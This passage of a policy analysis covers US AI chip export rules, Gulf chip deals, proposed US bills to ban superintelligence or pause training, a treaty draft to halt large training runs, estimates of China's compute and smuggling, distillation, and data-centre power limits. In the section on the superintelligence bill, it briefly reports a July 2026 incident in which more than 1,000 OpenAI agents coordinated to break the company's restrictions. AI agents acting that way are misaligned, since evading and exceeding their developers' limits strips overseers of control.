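The AI Diffusion Rule had the most detailed conditions, although BIS never enforced them. A company could apply for a status that let it import chips for data centres abroad without a licence for each shipment. In return, it had to accept 19 paragraphs of terms. These required it to prevent Chinese ownership or influence, stop relying on Chinese AI chips and report twice a year on where its own chips were. Its buildings could have no windows around the main servers and needed either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. It had to store the weights of the largest closed models on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave them. An accredited outside assessor had to certify the basic security measures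 every year.

None of the 19 paragraphs required anyone to red-team a model for dangerous abilities or to have a safety framework. The tests concerned security, such as whether intruders could get into the building. The terms did bar companies with this status from training the largest closed models outside the United States and its close allies without permission. This would have kept frontier training in countries whose governments might regulate it, but it didn't require those governments to regulate it.

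The H200 policy of January 2026 has the same gap. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an American laboratory to test sample chips from each shipment, but the laboratory doesn't test the models trained on them. One little-noticed term comes closer to a safety rule. If a buyer rents out its H200s, the buyer and its customers may not share model weights trained on those chips with anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop those customers from releasing open-weight models, as Chinese developers often do. The term doesn't seem to apply to a developer that buys H200s only for its own use.

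| Condition | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | H200 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have the chips | Nobody based in China or another arms-embargoed country, without permission | Chinese civilian users, with checks on remote customers |
| How many | Allied companies may put up to 25% of their AI computing power outside allied countries, and 7% in any one such country | China may get up to half the computing power shipped to US customers, for each chip |
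| Where training happens | Largest closed models only in allied countries, without permission | No rule |
| Protection of weights | Dedicated machines, limited data flow, vetted staff | Limits on passing on weights if the buyer rents out its chips |
| Red-teaming for dangerous abilities | Not required | Not required |
| Safety framework | Not required | Not required |

The Gulf deals appear to follow the same pattern. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building there. That November, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to each of G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Each allotment has the computing power of nearly 90,000 H100s, slightly more than the Horinger site has. The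 department said that both companies must meet strict security and reporting requirements but didn't mention testing models. Export licences are confidential, so they could include other terms.

Outside advice and proposed legislation have had similar priorities. CNAS recommended in July 2025 that the United States keep working with the Gulf states on secure data centres, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in compute. According to the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the AI OVERWATCH Act would speed up exports to allies for trusted American companies that meet "strong security and ownership standards".

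Security conditions help with safety, because a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards. But a company could follow every security rule and still release a dangerous model to everyone. The Diffusion Rule stated that its data-centre terms didn't prevent companies from publishing their weights.

The gap exists partly because security is easier to check than safety. An inspector can count chips and see whether a server room has windows, while experts still disagree about what makes a frontier model safe. The conditions also often fall on a company other than the model's developer, since BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says that the owner of the chips should apply.

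Neither problem rules out a safety condition. The Diffusion Rule already barred data centres from supporting censorship or unlawful surveillance, so a licence can restrict what customers do. BIS justified the rule partly by the danger that AI could help people make biological and chemical weapons, and it could have required tests for that danger. A licence could, for example, require an operator to refuse any training run above 10^26 operations unless the customer had a safety framework and agreed to let outside evaluators test the model before release. Governments could impose this condition without first defining a safe model, but they would have to decide what happens when a model fails the tests.

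### Banning or pausing training

Two bills in Congress would go much further. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the Senate bill to halt data-centre construction, links chips to safety law most directly. It would ban chip exports to countries that lack laws comparable to those it demands at home, including a requirement that the government approve AI products before release.

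This condition concerns safety, but the bill combines it with many others. The required laws must also prevent job losses, keep data centres from raising electricity bills, protect the climate and create union jobs. A country with strict testing and weak unions might not qualify. If almost no country can meet the conditions, the policy becomes a general export ban and gives governments little reason to adopt better safety laws.

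In September 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to restrict the models themselves. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Violators could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

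The bill's sponsors argue that AI companies have failed to act on their promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they would stop or pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. It also cites the July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents worked together to break the company's restrictions. Some current employees of AI companies support the bill.

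The proposed superintelligence ban might also apply to less advanced models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it covers systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has such traits. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, so its reach would depend largely on how the new agency measured these traits.

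Another objection is that other countries would carry on developing AI. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause, which is close to McGuire's estimate of the American lead. Washington could still punish an American company under US law for moving its training to the UAE, and could stop new shipments to an Emirati company that used Nvidia chips. But stopping a Chinese company that used Huawei chips would require an agreement with Beijing.

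The bill would make export controls and international agreements part of American policy, but as summarised, its pause wouldn't depend on either. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement, but replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for regulating American companies, but it doesn't address Chinese ones. The United States might lose only part of its lead in a pause of a few months, but setting up a new department and writing its rules would probably take longer.

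### A treaty to halt large training runs

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty to close these gaps. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the run in the worked example. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Sixteen H100s would take almost five years to reach 10^24 operations, but many small hidden sites could do more together. The treaty would therefore require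 governments to find the chips that already exist, using sales records, power use, intelligence and whistleblowers.

Even perfect monitoring of chips wouldn't be enough, because better methods would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. They would therefore also ban research that advances general AI, and verify the ban partly by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

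Delay makes such a treaty harder to design. The proposal dates from November 2025, and if training methods have since become three times as efficient, a run of 10^24 operations can now achieve what took 3 × 10^24 then. That is close to the 4 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a model near the frontier when they wrote. They also warn that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training.

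A system that tracks chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This reply will be much less convincing to someone who thinks superintelligence is far off or that many companies will reach it together. The treaty would also replace one dominant supplier with two dominant governments, the United States and China, which would be the first members of the council in charge. Other countries would have less say.

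The United States would have to give up its lead in AI, and China would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is willing to do this yet, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building. The channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 is a small step of that kind.

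## Whether chip controls decide who can train at the frontier

Available estimates suggest that Chinese companies have enough compute for several frontier training runs but only a fraction of what American companies have, and that their best models trail by roughly eight months. These estimates fall between Jensen Huang's claim that China has all the chips it needs and McGuire's claim that chips are the one thing it lacks. The controls explain part of the lag, but it's harder to say how much because Chinese AI companies also earn far less than their American rivals.

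### How much compute China has

The fullest public count of Chinese companies' AI chips is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk. It estimates that the companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by roughly the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
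| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

ChinaTalk puts China's total, including rented capacity, at about an eighth of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers had sold worldwide, though the share is actually 14%, closer to a seventh. Without the rented capacity, China has about 1.8 million, or 9%. That is close to Epoch AI's 10%, so the two mostly agree about the chips inside China.

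A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, worked backwards from the compute needed to train and run China's models and also arrived at a total of about 2.8 million. The two analysts didn't compare notes until they had finished. Both methods have such wide margins of error that the close match must be partly luck, and ChinaTalk claims only that its number is right to within an order of magnitude. A reader pointed ChinaTalk to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the count for chips inside China.

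The legal purchases are the best documented, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. Most are chips that Nvidia designed to comply with successive versions of the rules, including about 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s. Huawei made nearly four-fifths of the Chinese-made compute, and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, was a distant second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of compute in China, at least as measured by the chips' rated speeds.

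Rented capacity is the largest and least certain part of the count. Zakaria assigned a range to each overseas cluster he could identify, then multiplied the result to allow for those he couldn't. He asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the supply instead, and estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent. If ChinaTalk is right, Chinese customers were using about a ninth of that amount.

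Chinese companies can probably use rented chips abroad for large-scale training, though ChinaTalk also doubted this because of the delay in sending data between countries. During training, the chips exchange results with one another inside the data centre, so the distance to Beijing hardly matters. Several Chinese developers have trained models this way.

### How many chips are smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), which is higher than ChinaTalk's figure. That median is about a third of the compute inside China but only 3% of the world's.

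Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI lowered that number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gave about 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two estimates to get the 660,000 figure.

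The detection rate is the biggest unknown. Epoch AI based its guess partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling. A single case can also change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 after US prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

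ChinaTalk estimates that 378,000 chips were smuggled, and Epoch AI estimates 466,000. They disagree more about the type of chip than the number. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each with about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s.

Trade data suggests that smuggling is large. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the values in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy around 200,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the servers may not have contained AI chips, but Malaysia is only one smuggling route. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, says the cases it documented from six months of government records almost certainly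 understate the true volume.

### Why training and inference give different totals

H100-equivalents compare chips by how fast they do arithmetic, which matters most for pretraining. Inference depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, so the same stock of chips can look small for one purpose and large for the other.

The H20 is the clearest example. By arithmetic performance, China's 1.5 million H20s equal only about 224,000 H100s, but ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference. If each H20 counted as a full H100, the chips inside China would total 3.1 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.8 million. Similarly, CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips made up a median of 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, but only 6% of the inference capacity, because legal H20s added so much inference capacity.

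This may explain some of the disagreement between Huang and McGuire. China could have nearly enough chips to run its models but too few to train better ones.

National totals also overstate what any one developer can use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* makes this point about the world, and it probably applies even more to China, where dozens of companies develop large models. The run in the worked example would need 290,000 H100s for 100 days, about a tenth of ChinaTalk's total for China. The Chinese government could probably assemble the chips for one such run if it made it a priority, but a Chinese company would find it much harder because it has to outbid the others and keep serving its customers.

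### How much Huawei can add

If Huawei could make enough good chips, the controls would soon stop mattering. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Because these chips are weak, they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia, and would not fill the Colossus 2 site in Memphis.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. China makes little of it, so half of Huawei's 2026 chips seem to use slower memory that suits only some inference work. Epoch AI expects another 430,000 chips to use memory that Huawei stockpiled from Samsung or obtained through smuggling in 2025, and only about 240,000 to use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

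The stockpile should run out this year. If Huawei then has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI expects its output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China supplied in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Other estimates of Huawei's production in 2026 are similar or lower. McGuire's estimate of 4% of Nvidia's computing power was already based on Huawei making 2 million chips, and he expected the share to fall to 2% in 2027. In Senate testimony for the Hudson Institute, Feith cited an IFP estimate of 1–2% of American production. IFP's upper figure is equivalent to about 400,000 H100s, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate. IFP and Epoch AI may disagree about how many chips Huawei can make with stockpiled or slower memory. Using IFP's figure instead of Epoch AI's makes little difference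 to the comparison with Nvidia, but it could mean half as many new chips for Chinese developers.

These figures are also based on rated speeds, and Huawei's chips probably fall further short of their rated speeds in practice than Nvidia's do. Blablová and Rahman (2025) report in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that developers often describe Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their training programs from Nvidia's software. Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei's chips to catch up before 2030, partly because the controls on chip-making equipment keep China's factories from packing transistors as densely as TSMC does.

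AI compute outside China is growing quickly. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the AI compute inside China at the end of 2025.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between the models is much smaller. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average from 2023 to 2025. McGuire's figure for spring 2026 was eight months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the current lag at up to nine months.

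Most leading Chinese models seem to depend on American chips, though developers don't always say what they used. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, came out in January 2024. Companies such as ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training.

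There is less information about the newest models:

- **Kimi K3**, from the startup Moonshot AI, relied on Nvidia chips outside China. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report by The Information that these chips were decisive for its development.
- **DeepSeek V4** could run on both Nvidia and Huawei chips from the day of its release, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. That doesn't settle which chips DeepSeek trained it on.
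- **Qwen4-Max** came out in the same week as the November rule on renting, as Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, reports. Its developer, Alibaba, says its own T-Head chips can train very large models, but that isn't the same as saying they trained this one.

Chinese chips can train a large model. Graylin's food delivery company is evidence of that. Z.ai, another startup, has partly switched on a data centre that uses Chinese chips. But developers who could get Nvidia chips have mostly preferred them for training, even when they had to rent them in another country.

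### Why a large chip gap can mean a small model gap

A country with about a seventh of America's compute is only eight months behind, partly because the frontier moves so fast that a sevenfold gap in compute represents less than a year of progress.

Suppose, as estimated earlier, that frontier developers use five times as much training compute each year as the year before, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. Together these are equivalent to a 15-fold increase in compute every year. A rival with the same methods and a seventh of the compute would then trail by the time needed to grow sevenfold at that rate, which is ln 7 / ln 15, or 0.72 years (a little under nine months).

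The rival would be further behind if it couldn't keep up with new methods. If it had only the methods the leader used when the leader had the same amount of compute, the lag would be ln 7 / ln 5, or 1.2 years. The table applies both formulas to some of the compute ratios from earlier sections.

| US compute relative to China's | Where the ratio comes from | Lag with the same methods | Lag with older methods |
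|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | IFP's upper limit for 2026, if Nvidia could sell the B30A | 6 months | 10 months |
| 7 | Epoch AI's national shares | 9 months | 15 months |
| 12 | Rhodium's estimate for 2027 under strict enforcement | 11 months | 19 months |
| 31 | IFP's projection for 2026 with no exports or smuggling | 15 months | 26 months |

The nine months in the second row is close to the observed lag, but that could easily be a coincidence. The ratios describe countries, while the lag depends on the largest training runs, and nobody knows the growth rates precisely. The calculation is more useful for showing how much the controls could plausibly achieve. Raising the ratio from 7 to 12 would take a major enforcement effort and add only two to four months to the lead. The lead of 18 to 24 months McGuire hopes for would require a ratio of about 11 to 25 if China were stuck with older methods,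 and at least 58 if it kept up with new ones.

The same ratio would mean a longer lag if progress slowed. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the computing power used in frontier training runs. The leading developers' training compute has outpaced chip sales because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue forever. If their training compute also grew only 2.5-fold a year, a sevenfold gap would put China almost a year behind instead of nine months.

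Chinese developers keep up in training methods partly by inventing their own. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of using them all. DeepSeek also did much of the training in 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. DeepSeek reports training the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 1/300 of the run in the worked example. DeepSeek published these methods, so American developers could use them too.

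A developer can also send a stronger model a large number of questions and train its own model on the replies, which is called distillation. Constantin reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) that Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. If each exchange was 1,000 tokens long, they would total about 23 billion tokens, or about 1/3,500 of the text in the worked example. Training on that much text takes very little compute, and chip controls don't prevent it.

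But distillation helps followers more than it would help anyone take the lead, because a developer can only learn from models it can already query. American companies can also make distillation harder. Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI and Anthropic improved their safeguards, and a person familiar with the company said the safeguards had slowed its work.

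### What the November rule has changed so far

Tencent's statements show how long export controls can take to affect a large company. In November 2023, just after BIS tightened the chip rules, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had enough Nvidia chips for "at least a couple more generations" of its Hunyuan model, according to BusinessLIVE's *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local* (2023). Two years later, he said the company still had enough for its own use, as TMTPost's *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage* reports, though the shortage was limiting its cloud business. By then Tencent was also legally using Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a Japanese cloud company, according to OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025).

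After the November 2026 rule threatened that arrangement, Lau changed his message. He told analysts that the next version of Hunyuan would now take longer to train and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". On the same call, Tencent's strategy chief said he saw no impact on the cloud business, because it mainly does inference, which needs surprisingly few Chinese chips. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports both statements.

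Lau's admission is fairly good evidence, because executives don't usually tell investors that a product will be late without a reason. But it's a forecast made within days of the announcement, and Tencent might have an interest in telling Beijing that it needs help, or Washington that US rules hurt customers.

The difference between training and inference also fits what Chinese chips can do. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at about $40,000, with Huawei's best new chip, which it assumes will cost about $20,000. For each dollar, the Nvidia chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic but provides the same memory speed. Tencent may move up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and rentals to domestic suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). If it moved half, the same budget would buy about two-thirds as much arithmetic at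 those prices. If it had to move all of it, it would get less than a third. For inference limited by memory speed, it might lose little or nothing.

Tencent may not be able to spend the money. Chinese chipmakers can't keep up with demand, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. They are also losing access to foreign factories, because TSMC has suspended some orders for advanced chips from Chinese designers since the rule came out.

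Alibaba was more optimistic. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's progress on domestic compute was ahead of expectations, but that it was too early to know how the rule would affect the Qwen models. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which gives it a reason to praise T-Head's chips. Wu also said Alibaba might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

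Startups may be hit harder. Moonshot rents chips abroad to train its models, and people familiar with the company told Reuters that losing all access to those chips could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Its next model, Kimi K4, would then arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot is now looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

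### What H200 sales would add

The January 2026 policy could have had the opposite effect. It would reportedly allow China about a million H200s, equivalent to about a million H100s. That's more than Huawei's whole output for 2026, and would raise ChinaTalk's total for China by about a third. By the first formula above, this would shorten China's lag by just over a month. The effect is larger when measured against the new chips China gets in a year rather than everything it already has. Adding a million H200s to what Huawei supplies in 2026 would more than double that supply, which could shorten the lag by three months or more.

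So far the policy has done very little. According to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 22 April that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China because the Chinese government hadn't let companies buy them. Reuters had reported in January that Beijing had approved several hundred thousand, so approval evidently didn't lead to quick deliveries. During those months, China's restrictions did at least as much as US ones to keep the chips out.

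### Separating the controls from money

Even without export controls, Chinese developers would probably have less compute than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Being allowed to buy chips is also not enough to put a country at the frontier. European companies can buy Nvidia's best chips, yet the European Union had less than 5% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

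However, the controls also affect revenue, because a company that can't get chips can't serve as many customers. Lau said this was happening to Tencent's cloud business in 2025. Europe is also an imperfect comparison, since it has no equivalents of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Grey-market prices give a better idea of what the controls do by themselves. Nobody would pay extra for a smuggled chip if Chinese companies were short only of money. Epoch AI reports that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One seller charged $103 million for servers worth about $50 million. A developer that had to pay double for everything would get half as much compute for its money, which is equivalent to a delay of about three months on the formula above. The effect is probably larger for anyone who needs a frontier cluster, because it's hard to smuggle 100,000 chips to one site and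 Nvidia won't repair them.

The big companies' spending plans also suggest that chips limit them more than money does. Tencent made a profit of almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $12 billion on capital investment, more than six times as much as a year earlier. Yet one of Reuters' sources expects Tencent's total spending to fall in 2027, and three expect AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. A shortage of money can't easily explain why such a profitable company would cut back just after losing access to chips. Money may matter more for Moonshot and Z.ai, which are much smaller.

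The November rule offers a better test than anything before it, because it changed access to chips suddenly while each company's finances stayed much the same. But American developers were making distillation harder at the same time, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate. Z.ai had already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, and one person told Reuters that the new safeguards against distillation were partly to blame.

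Comparing companies could help to separate the two. Moonshot and Z.ai both face the tougher safeguards, but Moonshot depends heavily on chips abroad, while Z.ai has some Chinese chips of its own. If Moonshot's next model is delayed much longer than Z.ai's, the chip rule is more likely the cause. If both are delayed by about the same amount, distillation may matter more. A delay at Tencent while its inference business carried on as normal would also suggest that chips were the cause. The result won't be clear for a while, since data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get licences, and BIS may grant some. If Kimi K4 came out on Moonshot's usual six-month schedule after the company had lost its rented chips, that would be strong evidence for Huang's view.

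## Whether electricity decides where training happens

So far, electricity has affected where in the United States developers train more than which country they train in. The three largest AI sites in the world are in the United States, while the first buildings of the main Gulf project weren't yet in service in early December 2026. Electricity is a small part of the cost of training, so a developer that can't get a grid connection can usually afford an expensive alternative. This may change around 2030 if a single training run needs several gigawatts.

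### How much power the largest sites and runs need

Epoch AI estimates that in November 2026 the computing hardware at New Carlisle, the Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, could draw 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 was next with 946, followed by Abilene with 824. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. These figures leave out cooling. The biggest sites under construction will be about twice as large:

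| Site | Planned power for computing, in megawatts | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2,263 | 2028 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,925 | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate, New Mexico | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,531 | 2027 |

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the largest site would reach about 3,600 megawatts by May 2028, well above anything in the table. Growth may be slowing, but a larger site could still appear by then, because Epoch AI lists sites only once construction has started and some go from empty land to operation in under two years.

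*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, gives the most detailed forecast of the power a single training run will need. It projects that training compute will keep growing four- to fivefold a year. Power grows more slowly because leading chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, and because longer runs spread the work over more days. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and the length of runs by 15%, power grows by 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), or 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI gives a range of 2.2- to 2.9-fold. S&P Global lists the resulting forecast for the largest runs as 100 to 150 megawatts in 2025, 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028, and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

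The 2028 figure looks achievable, since any site in the table could power such a run if it did little else. No site under construction comes close to four gigawatts. The forecast for 2030 describes what developers will want if trends continue, and Epoch AI says it didn't model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power. Developers may also refuse to train for much longer, because a model that takes a year to train is out of date when it's finished. Compute might then grow more slowly than the forecast assumes.

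The whole industry needs far more power than any single training run. Epoch AI put the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The 2025 forecast described more than 100 gigawatts as plausible by 2030 and assumed that half would be in the United States. Reaching 100 gigawatts would take growth of only 27% a year from the 2025 level, so the forecast now looks low. Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that the American AI industry alone would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Energy Central reports that EPRI has since raised its forecast for data centres of all kinds and expects them to use 9–17% of American electricity by 2030, compared with 4–5% today.

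Much of the growth in AI's energy use may come from inference. Brookings quotes a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency which found that this use has "shifted decisively from training to inference". EPRI and Epoch AI had been less sure a year earlier, because customers' demand for better models also gives developers a reason to train larger ones. If the agency is right, developers should find it easier to keep training at home, because they can spread inference over many smaller sites, including foreign ones, and save the largest sites for training.

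### Why a grid connection takes years

A country can generate enough electricity over a year and still be unable to deliver 500 megawatts to a particular site in Virginia on a hot afternoon. Before a large customer connects, the grid operator simulates power flows at peak demand to find lines or transformers that would overload. It then tells the customer what upgrading them would cost. The utility builds the upgrades if the customer agrees to pay. If the customer withdraws, the operator may have to redo its studies for everyone behind it in the queue.

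Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they submitted since 2000 to connect power plants to the grid. Joining the queue costs almost nothing and operators take requests in order of arrival, so developers apply early, for projects that may never have customers, and sometimes for the same project in several places. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Data centres wait in a separate queue with similar problems. In October 2025, those hoping to connect to the main Texas grid had asked for 143.5 gigawatts, though the grid's total demand had never exceeded 85.9.

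Upgrades also take longer than they used to. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the wait for a large transformer averages more than two years in North America and can reach five. American companies built about 700 miles of new transmission lines a year from 2017 to 2021, compared with 2,000 miles a year from 2012 to 2016.

Works in Progress concludes that the United States is short of connections, not energy. I think this is a little too optimistic. It also reports that PJM, the largest American grid, failed in 2025 to buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand, and that the Texas operator expects to fall short in summer 2028. S&P Global projects a national shortfall of 15 gigawatts by 2030, against 85 gigawatts of requests from new data centres. The shortfall will be worse in some places, because much of the spare capacity is far from where companies plan to build.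 Location is therefore the main problem now, but generation could also become a problem within a few years.

It's harder to say whether power or chips hold American developers back more. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats electricity as the tightest limit on American computing capacity. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, and the Center for a New American Security concluded in 2026 that chip production is the main limit. If power were the tighter limit nationally, companies would have large numbers of chips they couldn't power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention chips sitting in warehouses only as a future possibility, which suggests that Epoch AI has been right so far.

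### Ways around the queue

**On-site gas.** When xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines to use while it waited for upgrades. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that getting on-site power takes a developer in the United States one to two years, and can let a data centre open a year or more earlier. OpenAI used turbines for part of Abilene's initial phase and had 147 megawatts running there in 13 months.

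On-site power costs more per kilowatt-hour than grid power in most places, partly because the owner has to buy spare generators in case one fails. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, doubling the price of the turbines lowers the value of a 100-megawatt data centre by $168 million, less than a third of what a year's delay costs.

Supply is a bigger problem. Delivery of large turbines now takes two to three years or more, and GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. Turbines also work better for a few hundred megawatts than for several gigawatts, and they pollute the air nearby. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that American data centres would take about as long as German ones if developers couldn't bypass the queue by burning gas on site. The American advantage in speed therefore depends partly on state rules that allow this.

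Batteries can power a site during the hours when the grid is short of electricity. A 500-megawatt site would need 2,000 megawatt-hours of storage to get through a four-hour peak. Batteries have become much cheaper, and companies can install them quickly. The main Texas grid had almost none in 2020 and 8.6 gigawatts by October 2025. Because batteries only store electricity, they don't help a site whose grid connection is too small all day, unless it also has its own generators or solar panels.

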